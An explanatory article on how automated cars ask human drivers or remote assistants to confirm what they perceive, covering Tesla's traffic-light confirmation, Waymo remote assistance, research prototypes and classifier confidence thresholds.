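# When an automated car asks a human what it sees: confirmation prompts and how reliably people answer them

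## What it means for a car to ask a human what it sees

A confirmation prompt is a question an automated car asks a human about what the car perceives or whether it may proceed, while the car keeps control of steering and speed. Such prompts exist in cars on sale, driverless taxis and driving simulators. The question may be about the colour of a traffic light, the meaning of a half-hidden sign, or whether a bus at the kerb has its stop signals on. The person who answers may sit behind the steering wheel or at a desk in another state. "Asking" here means that the car displays a message or plays a sound, and its software waits for an input.

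### One prompt at a traffic light

Tesla offers a feature that slows its Model S for traffic lights and stop signs while cruise control is on. The manual entry, Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, describes what happens at a green light. The display behind the steering wheel shows a notification that the car is about to slow down. The car then slows, and a red line on the display marks where it will stop. If the driver briefly presses the accelerator, the line turns grey and the car returns to its cruising speed. If the driver does nothing, the car stops at the line, even though the light is green.

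Like every other, this prompt has four parts: a trigger, a question, an answer and a default action. The trigger is the condition that makes the car ask. Tesla's is crude, because the car slows for every light it detects, including green, blinking yellow and unlit ones, however confident the software is about the colour. BMW's is narrower. Its cars brake on their own at simple red lights, and Nicolai Martin, a senior vice president at BMW, explained in Connected Automated Driving's *Wanted* that the car asks the driver to confirm when the system cannot determine which light applies. A trigger of that kind relies on calibration, the match between the software's confidence in its readings and how often they are right.

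The question doesn't have to contain words. Tesla's consists of a notification and a line on a screen. *ORIAS* (Colley, Askari and colleagues, 2021) describes a research prototype from Ulm University in Germany that uses full sentences. The system sounds an alert and highlights the object to be identified in a live camera picture on the centre touchscreen. It also displays an instruction to select the correct object or brake to take control, with buttons for likely answers below.

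An answer is any input the software accepts as resolving the question, and the response time is the time from the prompt to the completed answer. A Tesla driver can answer by touching the accelerator. In BMW's electric iX, the driver presses a button on the steering wheel, according to the manual (BMW, 2021). An ORIAS user can speak, or can hold a finger on a screen button until the car has passed the object, so that lifting the finger withdraws the answer. The car does not always act on an answer. If the light turns yellow after a Tesla driver has pressed the pedal, the car may still stop.

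The default action is what the car does if the driver doesn't answer, and it differs between Tesla and BMW. The Tesla stops. When the BMW's system is unsure at a junction, the car brakes for the light only if the driver confirms, so without an answer the braking is left to the driver. The reason Martin gave for requiring confirmation was that the car would otherwise brake by mistake too often, for instance at green lights.

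Each default has its own typical error. A Tesla driver who misses the prompt may get a false stop, where the car stops when it could have proceeded. Tesla warns that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and lead to a collision. A BMW driver who misses both the prompt and the light risks a false go, where the car proceeds when it should have stopped. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that cars with nobody at the wheel generally stop when they are unsure and ask for remote assistance.

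The person also has limited time to answer, from the prompt until the car must act without an answer. This time budget depends mostly on the physics of braking. Colley and colleagues assume a car driving in town at 50 km/h with sensors that reach about 100 metres. Braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 39 metres and 5.6 seconds to stop. That leaves 61 metres, or 4.4 seconds at full speed, before it must start braking. They add the two times to get a budget of 10 seconds, since an answer that comes while the car is slowing can still keep it from having to stop.

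For a distance d, a speed v and a deceleration a, the total time budget is d/v + v/(2a), of which d/v − v/(2a) is available before braking has to begin. The budget shrinks on a fast road. At 100 km/h, the same gentle braking takes 154 metres, which is more than the sensors' assumed range, so the car would have to brake harder. Full braking, which Colley and colleagues put at 8.9 metres per second squared, takes about 43 metres and leaves the driver about 2 seconds to answer before braking has to begin. They warn that the budget may be too small on highways.

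### Facts, approvals and takeovers

A car can ask a human for a fact, such as whether the light is green or whether a sign shows 30 km/h, and its software then decides what to do with the answer. It can also ask for approval of a manoeuvre, such as moving off or overtaking, in which case the human decides and the software carries out the decision. A takeover request, which demands that the driver resume the whole driving task, is not a confirmation prompt because the car gives up control.

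Colley and colleagues built two versions of ORIAS, one in which the driver reports facts and one in which the driver chooses actions. When the software cannot read a sign, the driver in the first version says what the sign is, and the car slows down if it is going too fast. In the second version, the driver says "slow down". Naming the sign reduces the driver to an additional sensor. Choosing the action gives the driver more control and responsibility, but requires a better grasp of the situation. For example, some speed limits apply only in rain. A driver naming such a sign only has to read it aloud, but one choosing the action must also consider whether the road is wet and how fast the car is going.

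*CooperationCaptcha* (Walch, Colley and Weber, 2019) describes an earlier design in which the car asks the driver only for a fact, without asking what it should do next. The name comes from the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The car shows the driver an image of a sign or light it has not recognised. The driver names it aloud or, in a version for more capable software, taps one of several candidates.

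*Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which the driver approves an automated car's manoeuvre. The car comes up behind a slower vehicle on a two-lane country road, which blocks its sensors' view of the oncoming lane. The touchscreen shows the question "Would you like to overtake?" If the driver approves, the car indicates, pulls out and steers past. Either the driver or the software can cancel the manoeuvre until the car has reached the oncoming lane.

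When a car asks for approval, a yes expresses what the driver wants, but it is only useful if the driver has checked that the road is clear. Tesla's traffic-light prompt also asks for approval, since pressing the pedal gives the car permission to proceed but does not report the light's colour. The software receives the same signal whether the driver means that the light is green, that the junction is empty, or only that the car should go.

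SAE, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the industry uses, calls a takeover request a "request to intervene." Its summary sheet, *Automated driving*, defines this as a notification that the human should promptly begin or resume driving. This demands much more of the driver than naming a sign. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), the driver has to regain awareness of the situation, interpret the request and physically take hold of the controls again.

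One encounter can involve several of these requests in turn. *Towards Cooperative Driving* (Walch, Sieber and colleagues, 2016) sets out a general procedure and applies it to a broken-down car in the lane. The automated car first alerts the driver and explains the problem. If its software finds possible solutions, the screen offers them: turn off before the obstacle, pass it on the left, or hand over control. If the driver rejects the proposals or does not react, the car defaults to a takeover request. If the driver still does not react, it defaults to an emergency stop.

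### Who gets the question

How much a person already knows when the car asks a question depends on what that person was supposed to be doing. SAE's scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5, sorts systems by the roles of human and machine. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases these roles on what is expected, even if someone performs them badly. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Three of these levels matter for confirmation prompts.

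At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still driving and "must constantly supervise", according to SAE's chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). Tesla's prompt falls under Level 2 when both cruise control and Autosteer, the company's steering function, are on; with cruise control alone, the driver steers. A supervising driver should know the colour of the light before the prompt appears.

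At Level 3 the system does all the driving under specific conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over when asked. Until then the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, so a prompt may reach someone who has not looked at the road for several minutes. Level 4 needs no human fallback, because the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself within the area or conditions it is built for. A passenger can still help. In Walch and Woide's overtaking design for Levels 4 and 5, a yes saves travel time, and the car can stay behind the slower vehicle if no answer comes.

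When a driverless taxi has no one in it, the question goes to a remote assistant. SAE added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" to its vocabulary in 2021, as Assembly reported. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that in remote driving, that person takes over the whole driving task.

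Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in cities including San Francisco and Austin, uses remote assistance on a large scale. Waymo (2024) says its cars and remote assistants communicate mainly through questions and answers. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones may ask which lane they close. The questions are often multiple-choice, according to a company statement quoted by The Autopian. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also "request a confirmation check", according to a company post reproduced by Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law. In Austin in January 2026, a car asked "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

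All of these are requests for facts or for a check, but Waymo's assistants can also tell a car to use a particular lane and, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. The company insists that this is not driving. A Waymo executive quoted by Futurism said its cars decide whether to "use or reject" the advice, and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave a US senator a similar account of its own specialists. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that even if the car is in charge of the driving task, a human may still perform part of it.

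He has a point, at least for some questions. The car's freedom to reject advice is useful when the software can check the advice against its sensor data, as when a proposed path runs into a wall. It is much less useful when the car has asked about something it could not determine itself. If the software cannot tell whether a bus has its signals on, the assistant's answer may well decide whether the car moves, regardless of who controls the wheels.

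### Why designers prefer the small question

When an automated car lacks only a piece of information, it can ask the human for it instead of handing over control. Walch and colleagues give the example of a stationary car in the lane outside a town. A human driver quickly sees whether it is an accident, a breakdown or someone parking badly, but the automated car senses only an object that does not move. The automated car's steering, braking and distance-keeping still work, and a takeover request would switch them all off because one piece of information is missing. Walch and colleagues therefore call many handovers gratuitous, and they expect drivers to find frequent ones annoying.

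A driver who has been absorbed in a film must also rebuild a picture of the traffic before driving safely, and may steer less steadily for a while afterwards. Colley and colleagues add that a scene too difficult for the automation is likely to be difficult for a human too, so it is a poor moment to withdraw the help the machine can still give. If the car asks only a small question, it can still act as a check on the driver. In the overtaking design, if the driver has overlooked an oncoming vehicle and the sensors detect it as the car pulls out, the car returns to its lane without anyone having to take the wheel.

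A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so when it cannot proceed on its own, it has to wait until somebody helps.

Colley and colleagues concede that ORIAS works only in a car that can detect when it has failed to classify an object, and that it does not cover objects the sensors have missed altogether. A red light that the camera never picked up, for example, produces no prompt. The approach also works best when only one object is unclear. When several are unclear at once, the driver faces a list of questions. It may be quicker to ask for one action that takes all the objects into account, but this demands more from the driver.

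### Late, wrong, or given without looking

An answer is late if the time budget runs out first, and the harm then depends on what the car does by default. In *CooperationCaptcha* the simulated car would eventually carry on as if it had recognised the object, which was harmless in a recorded video. Colley and colleagues objected that a real car could not always do this, and they had ORIAS slow down and stop, at the kerb if possible. They admit that an unexpected stop is also risky, because it may surprise drivers behind.

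A wrong answer arrives in time but misinforms the car. Calling a red light green can cause a false go, and calling a green light red can cause a false stop. Software can catch some mistakes. ORIAS would question a report of a 100 km/h sign in the middle of a city, and it asks for a more accurate answer if the human says only "a sign". But checking whether an answer is plausible requires independent information to compare it with. City speed limits fall within a roughly predictable range, whereas the car has no similar basis for predicting whether a particular light is red or green at a given moment.

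An answer given without looking is harder to detect, because it may be both prompt and correct. If a driver presses the accelerator every time the red line appears, their error rate is the share of prompts at which the car should have stopped. On a route with mostly green lights, this driver would usually be right without giving the car any information. Counting correct answers cannot reveal this without a record of where the driver was looking beforehand, which is why Walch and colleagues fitted the simulator for their overtaking experiment with an eye tracker.

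## How a car decides that it is unsure of a traffic light

A car that asks about a traffic light only in doubtful cases needs software that reads the light and estimates how likely the reading is to be right. If the estimate is too low, the car asks a human.

### From camera image to colour

The software has to find the lights in the camera image, pick the one that applies to the car's lane and work out which lamp is lit. It usually compares several frames of video, because the light may be blurred or blocked in a single frame.

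*Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a recognition system that runs on a cheap vehicle chip. A neural network takes the current frame and a few earlier ones, draws a box around every traffic light and labels each box with a state such as red, green or off. The network cannot identify which light applies to the car, so the system also uses an HD map, a detailed road map that includes the position of the light for each lane. The software uses the car's position and orientation to calculate where the light for its lane should appear in the image. It then draws a circle around that point, to allow for errors in the car's estimated position, and adopts the state of the nearest box centred inside the circle.

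Software without such a map needs a rule of thumb, such as following the largest and highest light in view. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) notes that these rules often fail at complex junctions. A red arrow for the turning lane may hang closer to the car than the green light for the car's own lane, so the car can read both colours correctly and still obey the wrong light. BMW's cars ask the driver in this situation.

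Once the software knows where the light is, the colour is fairly easy to identify. In a Google patent application, *Use of Uncertainty Regarding Observations of Traffic Intersections to Modify Behavior*, Ferguson and Fairfield (2014) compare the brightness of the red, yellow and green lamps and assume that the brightest is on. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which presents a dataset of unusual driving scenes, used a method almost as simple, sorting the bright pixels inside each light's outline by hue. Its results matched human labels for 97.81% of 11,318 lights. In one batch of 5,300, the method recognised more than 99% of the red lights and more than 99% of the green ones. Yellow caused most of the errors, perhaps partly because the hue ranges for red and yellow overlap. The classifier was given the outline of every light in advance, so a car that had to find the lights itself would do worse with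 this method.

Fan and colleagues' network had to find the lights as well as classify them. On video from four Chinese cities, it did both correctly for 80.8% of the lights with three frames and 91.1% with five. On video from eleven German cities, the figures were 72.9% and 77.1%. The best single-frame network they tested reached 75.5% on the Chinese video and 71.8% on the German. Using more frames also takes more computing, and going from three to five cut the speed on the Chinese video from 25 images per second to 13. These percentages cover every labelled light in every image, including lights for other lanes, so they don't measure how often a car would misread a junction, where it sees its own light many times as it approaches.

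### Glare, flicker and lights that have moved

When the sun is behind a signal, the lamps lose contrast. Ferguson and Fairfield therefore propose recording how often cars succeed in reading each signal, and at what times of day. Signals are also harder to read from far away and in the dark. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) shows a multimodal model, one that answers questions about images, mistaking a distant signal at night for a green one. The signal took up so little of the image that the model lost the signal's colour when compressing it.

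A branch or a lorry can hide part of a signal. According to Fan and colleagues, using several frames helps because the light may have been visible a moment earlier. A laser scanner cannot detect the light's colour, but it can detect an object between the car and where the light should be.

Many LED signals flicker too fast for the eye to notice, so a camera with a short exposure may record the lamp while it is off. Cameras with a rolling shutter expose the image row by row. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that stripes appear in the picture if the shutter and the lamp run at similar frequencies.

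The software needs a record longer than a few frames to tell a slowly flashing signal from a broken one. If a red light flashes once a second and is dark for half of each second, five frames recorded at 15 frames per second may all show a dark signal, because they span only about a quarter of a second. Yellow and unlit signals are also rare in ordinary traffic, so the software has few examples of them to learn from. Fan and colleagues gave such rare cases more weight when training their network.

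Roadworks can make the map wrong. If workers have moved the signal, the circle in the image may contain no light, or a light meant for other traffic. A temporary signal may also look unlike anything in the training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested this problem on traffic signs, using hardware small enough for a car, and measured 37.05% accuracy on signs that looked unfamiliar. Some of these signs belonged to none of the 41 categories the classifier had learned, so every answer it could give was wrong. A traffic-light classifier with a fixed list of states has the same limitation.

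Some recent driving models describe the scene in words before they plan a movement. *VLADriveBench* (2026) compared these descriptions with the true state of the light. A model called ORION named the colour of red lights correctly every time from far away, 80.7% of the time at medium range and 54.0% of the time close up, where it called the light green in nearly half the cases. These results suggest that driving closer may not resolve a car's doubts about a light. Another model, Alpamayo R1, was right about green lights at medium range 40.9% of the time, while a later version, Alpamayo v1.5, stayed above 80% at every distance. The comparison leaves out moments when a model did not mention the light.

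### What a confidence of 0.99 means

A classifier gives each possible colour a score and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers usually treat the largest of these numbers as the confidence. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the readings it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are right. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that the confidence of neural networks is often miscalibrated.

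Take an invented classifier that has read 10,000 lights and, for simplicity, only ever reports three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Readings | Errors if well calibrated | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,000 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 80 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 250 | 440 |

This classifier is overconfident at every level. The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of readings. Here it is only 0.019, or about two percentage points, although the classifier makes 76% more errors than its stated confidence implies. The average gap can be small even when the relative gap is large among the confident readings, where it matters most. Engineers can also track the error separately for night, rain or low sun, since a classifier that is well calibrated at noon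 may not be at dusk.

The usual fix is temperature scaling. Before converting the scores to confidences, the software divides them all by a number T, which engineers choose using labelled images kept out of the training. If the scores are 5 for green, 1 for red and 0 for yellow, the confidence in green is 0.98. With T = 2, it falls to 0.82. Green still has the highest score, so the scaling does not correct the reading if the light is actually red.

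Calibration also can't distinguish right readings from wrong ones that have the same confidence. Engineers could correct the top row of the table to 0.98, which would be accurate, but the 180 wrong readings in that row would still have the same confidence as the 8,820 right ones. All these checks also rely on correct labels. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, found traffic lights that labellers had left out and lights whose label changed from one frame to the next.

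### Other signs of doubt

A single network's confidence is unreliable, so engineers can train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and average their results. If four networks give green a probability of 0.95 and a fifth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.77, which is low enough to suggest uncertainty even though each network was confident. The networks tend to disagree where they had little training data. But networks trained on similar images can all make the same mistake, and the average is then as confident as the individual networks.

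Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes the procedure. Engineers choose an acceptable miss rate α, say 1%, and collect n labelled examples that the network was not trained on, say 999. For each example they compute a score that is high when the network did badly. A common choice, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026), is one minus the probability the network gave to the true answer. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, here the 990th. If that score is 0.93, the set for a new light includes every colour whose probability is at least 0.07.

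If the network scores green at 0.97, the set contains only green and the car can proceed. If it scores green at 0.90, red at 0.08 and yellow at 0.02, the set contains green and red, and the car has a reason to ask. Across many lights, the set will include the true colour at least 99% of the time. This holds only if new lights resemble the 999 examples, and a temporary signal at a building site may not. The 99% is also an average, so the misses may cluster in one kind of case, such as red lights in low sun.

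The car can also compare one source of information with another. Ferguson and Fairfield consider two signals that control neighbouring lanes with the same path through the junction. Uncertainty is low if both appear red. It is high if one appears green and the other red, because such signals rarely differ, or if the software cannot read one of them. Uncertainty also rises when the map shows a signal that the camera does not find, because someone may have moved it.

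### Setting the threshold

The confidence threshold is the level below which a reading counts as doubtful. For the invented classifier, the choice looks like this:

| The car asks when confidence is below | Questions | Errors among them | Errors that pass without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 200 | 100 | 340 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 260 | 180 |
| Any level (it always asks) | 10,000 | 440 | 0 |

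With a higher threshold, the car catches more errors but asks more often, and the added questions are less likely to concern an error. At 0.70, half of the questions concern a misread light. Raising the threshold to 0.95 adds 800 questions, and one in five of those concerns an error. Asking every time adds another 9,000, and only one in 50 of those concerns an error. A person who has confirmed 49 green lights in a row may well confirm the fiftieth without looking. The car's overconfidence also misleads whoever sets the threshold. At 0.95, its stated confidence implies that 90 errors will be missed, but the real number is 180.

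The confidence threshold can vary by object. In the Waymo patent *Methods and Systems for Keeping Remote Assistance Operators Alert*, Fairfield and Herbach (2020) suggest a lower threshold for objects that demand a quick reaction, such as another car's brake lights, so that the software acts without waiting for help. By the same logic, a designer could require more confidence for a green light than for a red one, so that the car is less likely to go when it should stop.

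A car whose confidence falls below the threshold can try other steps before asking a human. In Ferguson and Fairfield's design, a car that is too uncertain about a green light can treat it as yellow or red and slow down while it gathers evidence. Cross traffic that keeps moving suggests that the light is red, and so does a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. The car may also move for a better view, receive the state of the light by radio if the signal transmits it, or ask the driver or a passenger. Each step uses part of the time budget. Waymo says its cars also settle most ambiguous situations by themselves.

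When the car asks, the software can base the question on its own uncertain classification. Fairfield and Herbach give the example of a red light that the software has classified as green with low confidence. The remote assistant sees the image and the question "Is the light in this traffic signal green?", which suggests the wrong answer. Answering "no" also doesn't establish whether the light is red, yellow or off, although their design lets the assistant enter the correct identification instead.

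A car can also decide to ask based on the situation rather than its confidence. *Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles in predetermined situations* (Fairfield, Furman and Herbach, 2019) describes a car that asks whenever it recognises a situation from a list drawn up in advance. This avoids the problem of calibration, but it works only for situations that someone thought to list and that the car can recognise. These patents record what Google and Waymo wanted to protect, and the companies' cars may work differently.

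### Asking another model first

A doubtful reading could go to a larger model before it goes to a person. *Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* (Fairfield and Herbach, 2016), a patent Google filed in 2014, allows the helper to be a remote human, a passenger or "a more powerful remote computer" that can resolve what the car's own computer cannot. Waymo was still seeking a further patent in the same family in May 2026, according to Prosecution Insights' *Remote Assistance for an Autonomous Vehicle in Low Confidence Situations*. *LAVQA* (2025), a research design, sends the uncertain car's question straight to a human operator, with a picture that shows how the risk develops before the answer arrives.

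A second model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. If two models each misread 2% of lights and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04% of lights. If glare in the shared camera image causes all the errors, both are wrong on the same 2% and give the same wrong answer.

*Commit2Drive* (2026) tested a single model, ORION, which has one part that detects objects and another that answers questions in words. It compared both parts with the true state of a simulated world over 26,638 frames. When the question was whether a vehicle or person would meet the front of the car within three seconds, the verbal answer contradicted the model's own detection on 12.9% of the frames scored for this question. The verbal answer was wrong in 84% of the scored disagreements, so letting it overrule the detector would have added errors. For red lights, the two parts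 were equally accurate, so a disagreement is a good reason to ask a human but gives the car little help in choosing between the two readings.

### Errors that never become a question

Every method so far needs some sign of doubt, so none can catch a light that the software misreads with high confidence. In the invented example, 180 such errors pass a confidence threshold of 0.95.

If the camera misses a light, the car has no colour reading and so no confidence to compare with the threshold. This can happen even when the detector has picked up a trace of the light, because detectors propose many faint candidates and software normally discards the weakest to avoid braking for shadows. In *PaniCar* (2025), a standard research detector was run on images from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. It gave a vehicle a confidence of 0.98 with its emergency lights off and 0.03 with them on. The detector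 was not Tesla's and the object was not a traffic light, but a traffic light that scored 0.03 would probably be discarded. Fairfield and Herbach's 2020 patent allows the car to treat an object below the threshold as either present or absent.

Misses are also hard to count. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its system missed 0.67% of traffic signs by day and 0.17% at night. Signs reflect headlights well, and slower driving at night gives the camera more frames of each sign. But people checking the images also struggle to see distant signs in the dark, and a sign that neither they nor the software detected goes uncounted. The paper therefore treats the night figure as a lower bound.

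Two measures can catch some of these errors. If the HD map shows a signal where the car detects none, the car can slow down or ask. The car can also request a check even when its confidence is high, which Fairfield and Herbach propose for the objects that matter most to safety, including traffic lights. But in their proposal the car acts on its own reading while it waits, or before it asks, so the correction may arrive after the car has entered the junction. Asking at every detected light, as Tesla's cars do, catches confident misreadings if the driver looks up, but not lights that the camera has missed. Neither measure produces a question when the camera misses a temporary light that is not on the map.

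## Tesla's requirement that drivers confirm at traffic lights

Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control asks the driver for confirmation at almost every traffic light it detects, however clear the camera's view. It works while the driver is using cruise control or Autosteer. Tesla released it in spring 2020 and still labels it a beta, or test version.

A hacker known as Green shared the manual for Tesla's traffic-light and stop-sign feature shortly before its release. The manual text in Electrek's *Tesla self-driving traffic light and stop-sign interaction explained in leaked manual* already describes the slowing at green lights and the red stop line. Drivers could confirm by pressing the accelerator or pushing down the gear lever. When the feature was released, owners who switched it on saw a notice that they had to confirm at "all traffic controls, including green lights, blinking lights,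 and off lights", according to The Drive's *Newest Tesla Autopilot Update Makes the Car Stop at Green Lights*.

The Drive also describes an early demonstration video by a Tesla owner. The car braked for no reason under an overpass, failed to recognise a stop sign where two junctions were close together, and tried to cross a divided highway because it had misread the junction's layout. The owner remarked that all the braking was probably upsetting the driver behind. One owner's video can't provide an error rate, but it does show a limit of the prompt. The car asked for confirmation at lights it had recognised correctly, but it did not prompt the driver about the stop sign because it had missed it.

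### A green light, step by step

When a driver approaches a green light with cruise control on and no car ahead, the software first determines whether the light applies to the car. According to Tesla's manual, the display shows relevant lights in bold and fades others, such as those over a neighbouring lane, which the car does not respond to. If the light is in bold, the car displays the message and the red stop line and begins to slow down. As soon as the driver presses the accelerator, the car returns to its cruising speed, or to the speed of the traffic ahead if that is lower.

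The manual doesn't specify how long drivers have to confirm, but the gentle braking that Colley and colleagues assumed for ORIAS gives a rough idea of how much a late answer slows the car. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 2.5 metres per second squared has to start 39 metres before the line. If the driver presses the pedal two seconds later, the car has slowed to 32 km/h and is 16 metres from the line. After four seconds, it has slowed to 14 km/h and is 3 metres from the line. If the light is green, the driver behind sees no reason for the car to be braking to a stop.

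Tesla points out that drivers can minimise the slowing by pressing to confirm as soon as the line appears. But the light is then furthest away, so it is hardest to read and has the most time to change before the car reaches it. The software partly compensates by continuing to monitor the light after the press. If the car stops because the light has changed, the driver has to press again to proceed.

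The default action and the effect of a press depend on the situation:

| Situation | If the driver does nothing | If the driver presses the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Green or unlit light, no car ahead | The car slows and stops | The car continues |
| Green light, car ahead driving through, hands on the wheel | The car continues and the display shows a green line | The car needs no press |
| Red light | The car stops | The car should not go until the light changes |
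| Stop sign | The car stops | The car ignores the press until it has stopped |
| Turning lane at a traffic light | The car stops | The car goes straight on unless the driver steers |
| Roundabout, in the Canadian manual | The car stops | The car continues, but the driver must steer |

At a stop sign, the car accepts the driver's confirmation only once it has stopped at the line, where it is easier to look both ways. At a traffic light, it accepts confirmation from much further back. If the driver confirms in a turning lane, the car drives straight ahead, even with the turn signal on.

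Tesla says the car is not meant to drive through a red light, so a driver who absent-mindedly confirms while approaching one should send the car through only if the software has also misread the light. The manual is less clear about a car that has already stopped at a red light, because its examples of when to confirm include both the light turning green and the car having come to a complete stop.

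### The accelerator press as an answer

A pedal is a convenient way to answer because the driver can press it without looking away from the road or letting go of the wheel, whereas a touchscreen button usually requires a glance. Pressing the pedal also takes up little of the time available to respond.

But the driver can only use the pedal to say yes, and has no way to report a red light. A driver who sees one can either do nothing and let the car stop, or brake, which cancels cruise control or Autosteer. If the driver does nothing, the software can't tell whether they have seen the red light or are looking at a phone. This is acceptable as long as stopping is safe, because the car stops either way.

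The pedal also makes the car go faster, so a driver who feels the car slowing down may press it just to regain speed. The software treats this as permission to cross the junction. The slowing gives the driver time to answer, but it could also lead a driver to confirm without having looked at the light.

Tesla has been inconsistent about what drivers are confirming at traffic lights. Its 2020 release notes, reproduced in Teslascope's *Release Notes*, told drivers to press "to confirm that it is safe to proceed". In the current manual, Tesla asks them to confirm that they want to proceed. Only the 2020 wording implies that the driver has checked the junction. Tesla still holds the driver responsible for deciding whether to stop or go.

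Drivers used to be able to confirm by pressing either the accelerator or the drive stalk, the lever on the steering column. Tesla's 2022 Model 3 manual lists both methods, but the 2026 manuals mention only the accelerator.

### Asking at every light

A driver can't tell from a prompt that appears at every light whether the software is unsure. The invented classifier misreads 440 of 10,000 lights, or 4.4%. If the car asks only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.70, half of its questions concern a misread light, and a driver who knew this would have reason to look carefully whenever a prompt appeared. If the car asks at all 10,000 lights, a prompt leaves the chance of a misreading at 4.4%.

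Unlike BMW's approach of asking only in doubtful cases, asking every time gives the driver a chance to catch misreadings the system makes with high confidence. This protection depends on the driver's attention, which frequent prompts may reduce.

Neither approach helps with a light the car hasn't detected. Tesla warns that if no red line appears at a junction, the car will not slow down or stop. Trees, lorries, hills, sharp curves, heavy rain or direct sunlight may hide the light from the cameras. Maps are only a partial backup, because even the newest lack some traffic lights and stop signs. The car may also fail to stop at railway crossings or at temporary lights, such as those at building sites.

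If the display shows no line at a junction, there may be no traffic light, the software may have assigned the light to another lane, or the camera may have failed to detect it. Only the driver can tell which, by looking at the junction. The car doesn't slow for a light it hasn't detected, so a driver who has learned to look up when the car slows gets no reminder where their attention matters most. Tesla therefore tells drivers never to assume that the car can detect a light just because they can see it.

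### How Tesla relaxed the requirement

Within months, Tesla dropped the confirmation for one common case, letting cars in the United States follow another vehicle through a green light without asking. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020) dates the new manual text to June 2020. Teslarati's *Tesla explains Autopilot's automatic green light response for US market* adds that the car had to detect the driver's hands on the wheel and could not be in a turning lane. Teslarati reported that Tesla later extended the exception to Australia, the United Kingdom, Belgium and Switzerland. The manuals for Iceland, the Netherlands and Canada now include it too.

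In effect, the driver in front confirms that the light is green by crossing the junction. If the software also reads the light as green, the Tesla has two pieces of evidence that are at least partly independent. Ferguson and Fairfield's patent application used the movement of other traffic in a similar way. The movement of the vehicle in front is weaker evidence when the light is about to change, because that vehicle may cross just in time and the Tesla may not. Hands on the wheel are also poor evidence that the Tesla's driver is watching, since a person can hold the wheel while looking at the screen.

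The exception is more worrying at unlit lights. It appears to cover them too, because Tesla's manual puts them in the same row as green lights in its list of responses. Where the law treats an unlit light as a four-way stop, each car has to stop and take its turn, so one car driving through doesn't mean the next one may follow.

In October 2020, *Tesla update enables Autopilot to go on green* (Mahoney, 2020) described a planned version that would drive through green lights with no car ahead and ask the driver only in uncertain cases, such as when a red light it had been waiting at had just turned green. Such a prompt would have given the driver a reason to look closely. But Tesla's 2026 manuals still require drivers to confirm with a press at every green light unless there is a car ahead to follow.

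Tesla's automatic lane changes also required confirmation at first, as Electrek noted. Tesla had removed that requirement after more than five months, according to Teslarati.

Tesla removed the need for drivers to confirm at traffic lights by offering a different system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, FSD attempts to drive the whole route, including junctions, while the driver watches. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. If the driver doesn't react, a car that uses the confirmation prompt stops, even at a green light, whereas a car using FSD does whatever the software has decided, which may mean driving through a red light it has misread.

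TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology* (2026) describes BMW Symbiotic Drive, a Level 2 system due in Germany in early 2027. Cameras in the cabin follow the driver's gaze to detect the intention to change lanes, the steering wheel registers the driver's input, and the car then changes lanes. A driver can confirm with Tesla's pedal without looking up, whereas BMW's system uses the driver's gaze as part of the confirmation. However, a glance towards the next lane doesn't prove that the driver noticed a motorcycle there.

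### Which cars still ask

Whether a Tesla prompts its driver to confirm at traffic lights depends on the country, the car's age and what the owner has paid for. In the United States, Tesla lists the feature for "select" vehicles only and tells owners to check the touchscreen. Since January 2026, new cars have come with cruise control but without Autosteer, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Buyers who want the car to steer have to pay for FSD. Existing owners keep the features they bought, according to Carscoops. The prompt needs only cruise control, so new cars without Autosteer could still show it.

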